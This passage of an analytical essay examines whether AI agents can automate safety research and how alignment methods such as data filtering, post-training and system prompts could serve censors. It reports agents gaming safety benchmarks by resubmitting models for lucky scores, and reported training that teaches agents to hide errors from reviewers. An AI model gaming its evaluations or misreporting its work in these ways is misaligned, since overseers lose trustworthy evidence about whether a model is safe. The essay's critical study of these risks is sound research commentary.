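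Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what caused the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. He has a point, since knowledge of how to automate research is as easy to redirect as the agents themselves. But withholding the explanation leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate.

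Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research went to safety in one week of July, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. These figures may understate the safety effort, because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, also reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing.

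### Whether safety can be scored

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that safety research is harder to automate than capability research because its results are harder to check. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what an experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy.

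A developer who wants a model to write better code can give it programming problems and count the correct solutions. But researchers can't safely give a powerful model the opportunity to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from the results.

Training can make an agent's research harder to judge. If people reward an agent for research that looks convincing, it will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

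Even sound experiments can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose each of three tests has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, but if they share a blind spot, the chance is 10 per cent, a hundred times as high. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so many of their experiments together may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

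Capability research has fuzzy questions too. The question about detecting changed data had little to do with alignment, and the agent still answered it badly. But if an agent proposes a bad way to make a model more capable, the next training run will usually reveal the mistake. If it wrongly concludes that a model is safe, the developer may find out only after releasing the model.

The ten failures were a favourable test for the plan because each already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that new or rare failures may have none. Some failures may also appear only when a model works on a task for days, so an agent could not test hundreds of remedies at half an hour each. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

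Agents can probably do a great deal of safety research, but mostly the kind that resembles capability research. People can make more safety research suitable for agents by building better tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck for code at Anthropic. Human review is likely to be a bottleneck in safety research too, for the judgements that nobody has managed to turn into a score.

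### What a censor could do with alignment methods

A successful alignment method can itself be redirected. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic tools". The methods make a model follow somebody's intentions and values, and nothing in them ensures that these are good. Ball and Hackemann describe three places where a developer can intervene, and how a censor or propagandist could use each one:

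| Method | Protective use | Possible misuse | What it takes | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Remove abusive or dangerous text | Remove historical facts or political opinions | Control of the original training and very large computing resources | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Reward helpful and harmless answers | Reward answers that favour a government or owner | Access to the model's parameters and moderate to high computing resources | Persistent, but further training can undo it |
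| Controls during use | Add hidden instructions and block harmful answers | Promote a political view and block criticism | Access to the running system and little expertise | Superficial |

Every alignment method suppresses or changes some answers. Ball and Hackemann count this as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The second criterion is rather broad, since many ordinary business decisions might meet it. Both criteria concern who benefits and who is harmed, and neither depends on a technical difference between protection and censorship.

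### How good the evidence is

The best evidence comes from China. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that its internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe". Developers also need 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, for example. A developer elsewhere might use the same kind of list to make a model refuse requests for help building a bomb.

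Chinese companies also reportedly use keyword lists to remove political material from training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for biological threats began with a list of terms too.

Ball and Hackemann's other examples are less convincing. Some Western models censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese, apparently because the available Chinese text reflects government censorship. This is a serious problem, but the developers did not use an alignment method to cause it.

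Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, and the model's political tone soon changed. The change apparently came from its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. An owner can thus quickly change the answers a model gives millions of people. But an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler, so Musk's control was crude. Better alignment methods might have given him the political change without the scandal, a possibility that worries Ball and Hackemann.

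The examples show that people use these methods for political control, but not how much alignment research has added to that control. Governments censored newspapers and search engines long before language models existed, and keyword lists are an old tool. A better test would measure how much more forbidden material the newer methods block than keyword lists do, and how many harmless answers the newer methods block by mistake.

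### Replies to the censorship argument

Ball and Hackemann consider the reply that a government can censor AI without alignment methods by banning models it dislikes. This is true but not very reassuring, because a ban deprives the country of a useful technology, while alignment may let the government keep the technology and remove only the criticism. As in Morrow's argument, the method matters because it makes an existing goal easier to achieve.

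Ball and Hackemann also consider the reply that laws and courts prevent such abuse in democracies. They point out that although laws can restrain governments, the US Constitution's protection of free speech might protect a company that slants its own model.

Some aims of alignment conflict with propaganda. Training a model not to deceive people, or to admit uncertainty, makes it less willing to repeat an official lie. GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories may be an example. The same training method may work for any purpose, but a model that has learned to be honest is more useful for some purposes than for others.

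This is a good defence against somebody who can only give the model instructions, but it is much weaker against a developer, or a government that can command one, because they can choose what the model learns. They may not need the model to lie, since it can censor a subject by politely declining to discuss it.

Resistance to jailbreaks is especially easy to redirect towards censorship. A model that recognises disguised requests for bomb-making instructions may use the same skill to recognise disguised questions about a massacre that a government wants to hide. Some people therefore see jailbreaks, like VPNs, as a way to protect free access to information, but jailbreaks also help people who want bomb-making instructions.

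Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because badly aligned models also harm people. They recommend independent audits, public tests for censorship and competition between models. Competition helps only people who are free to choose another model, so it would do little in a country that blocks foreign ones. Tests would help more people discover what a model leaves out. But they would also give a research agent a score, and a censor could ask the agent to worsen it.

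### Swapping the target and the limit

Chen and colleagues kept everything that makes a research agent useful for improving capabilities, including its programming skill, its tools and its ability to test many ideas cheaply. They changed the benchmarks it was optimizing for and used tests of general ability as a constraint instead of a target. They also had to add a hidden test and rules about training data, because a better safety score is useful only if the behaviour extends beyond the benchmark.

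The agents still pursued the score itself. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. People also still had to decide what was worth measuring, which matters more in safety research because the wrong measure can make a dangerous model look safe.

Turning the agents back to capability research would require little more than swapping the target and the limit, so that they raised general ability scores without making the model less safe. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, which lets other safety researchers build on them but also makes the swap easier for anyone with a capable model. A censor could leave both the target and the limit as they are, with refusal still the target, and replace the list of dangerous requests with a list of forbidden subjects.
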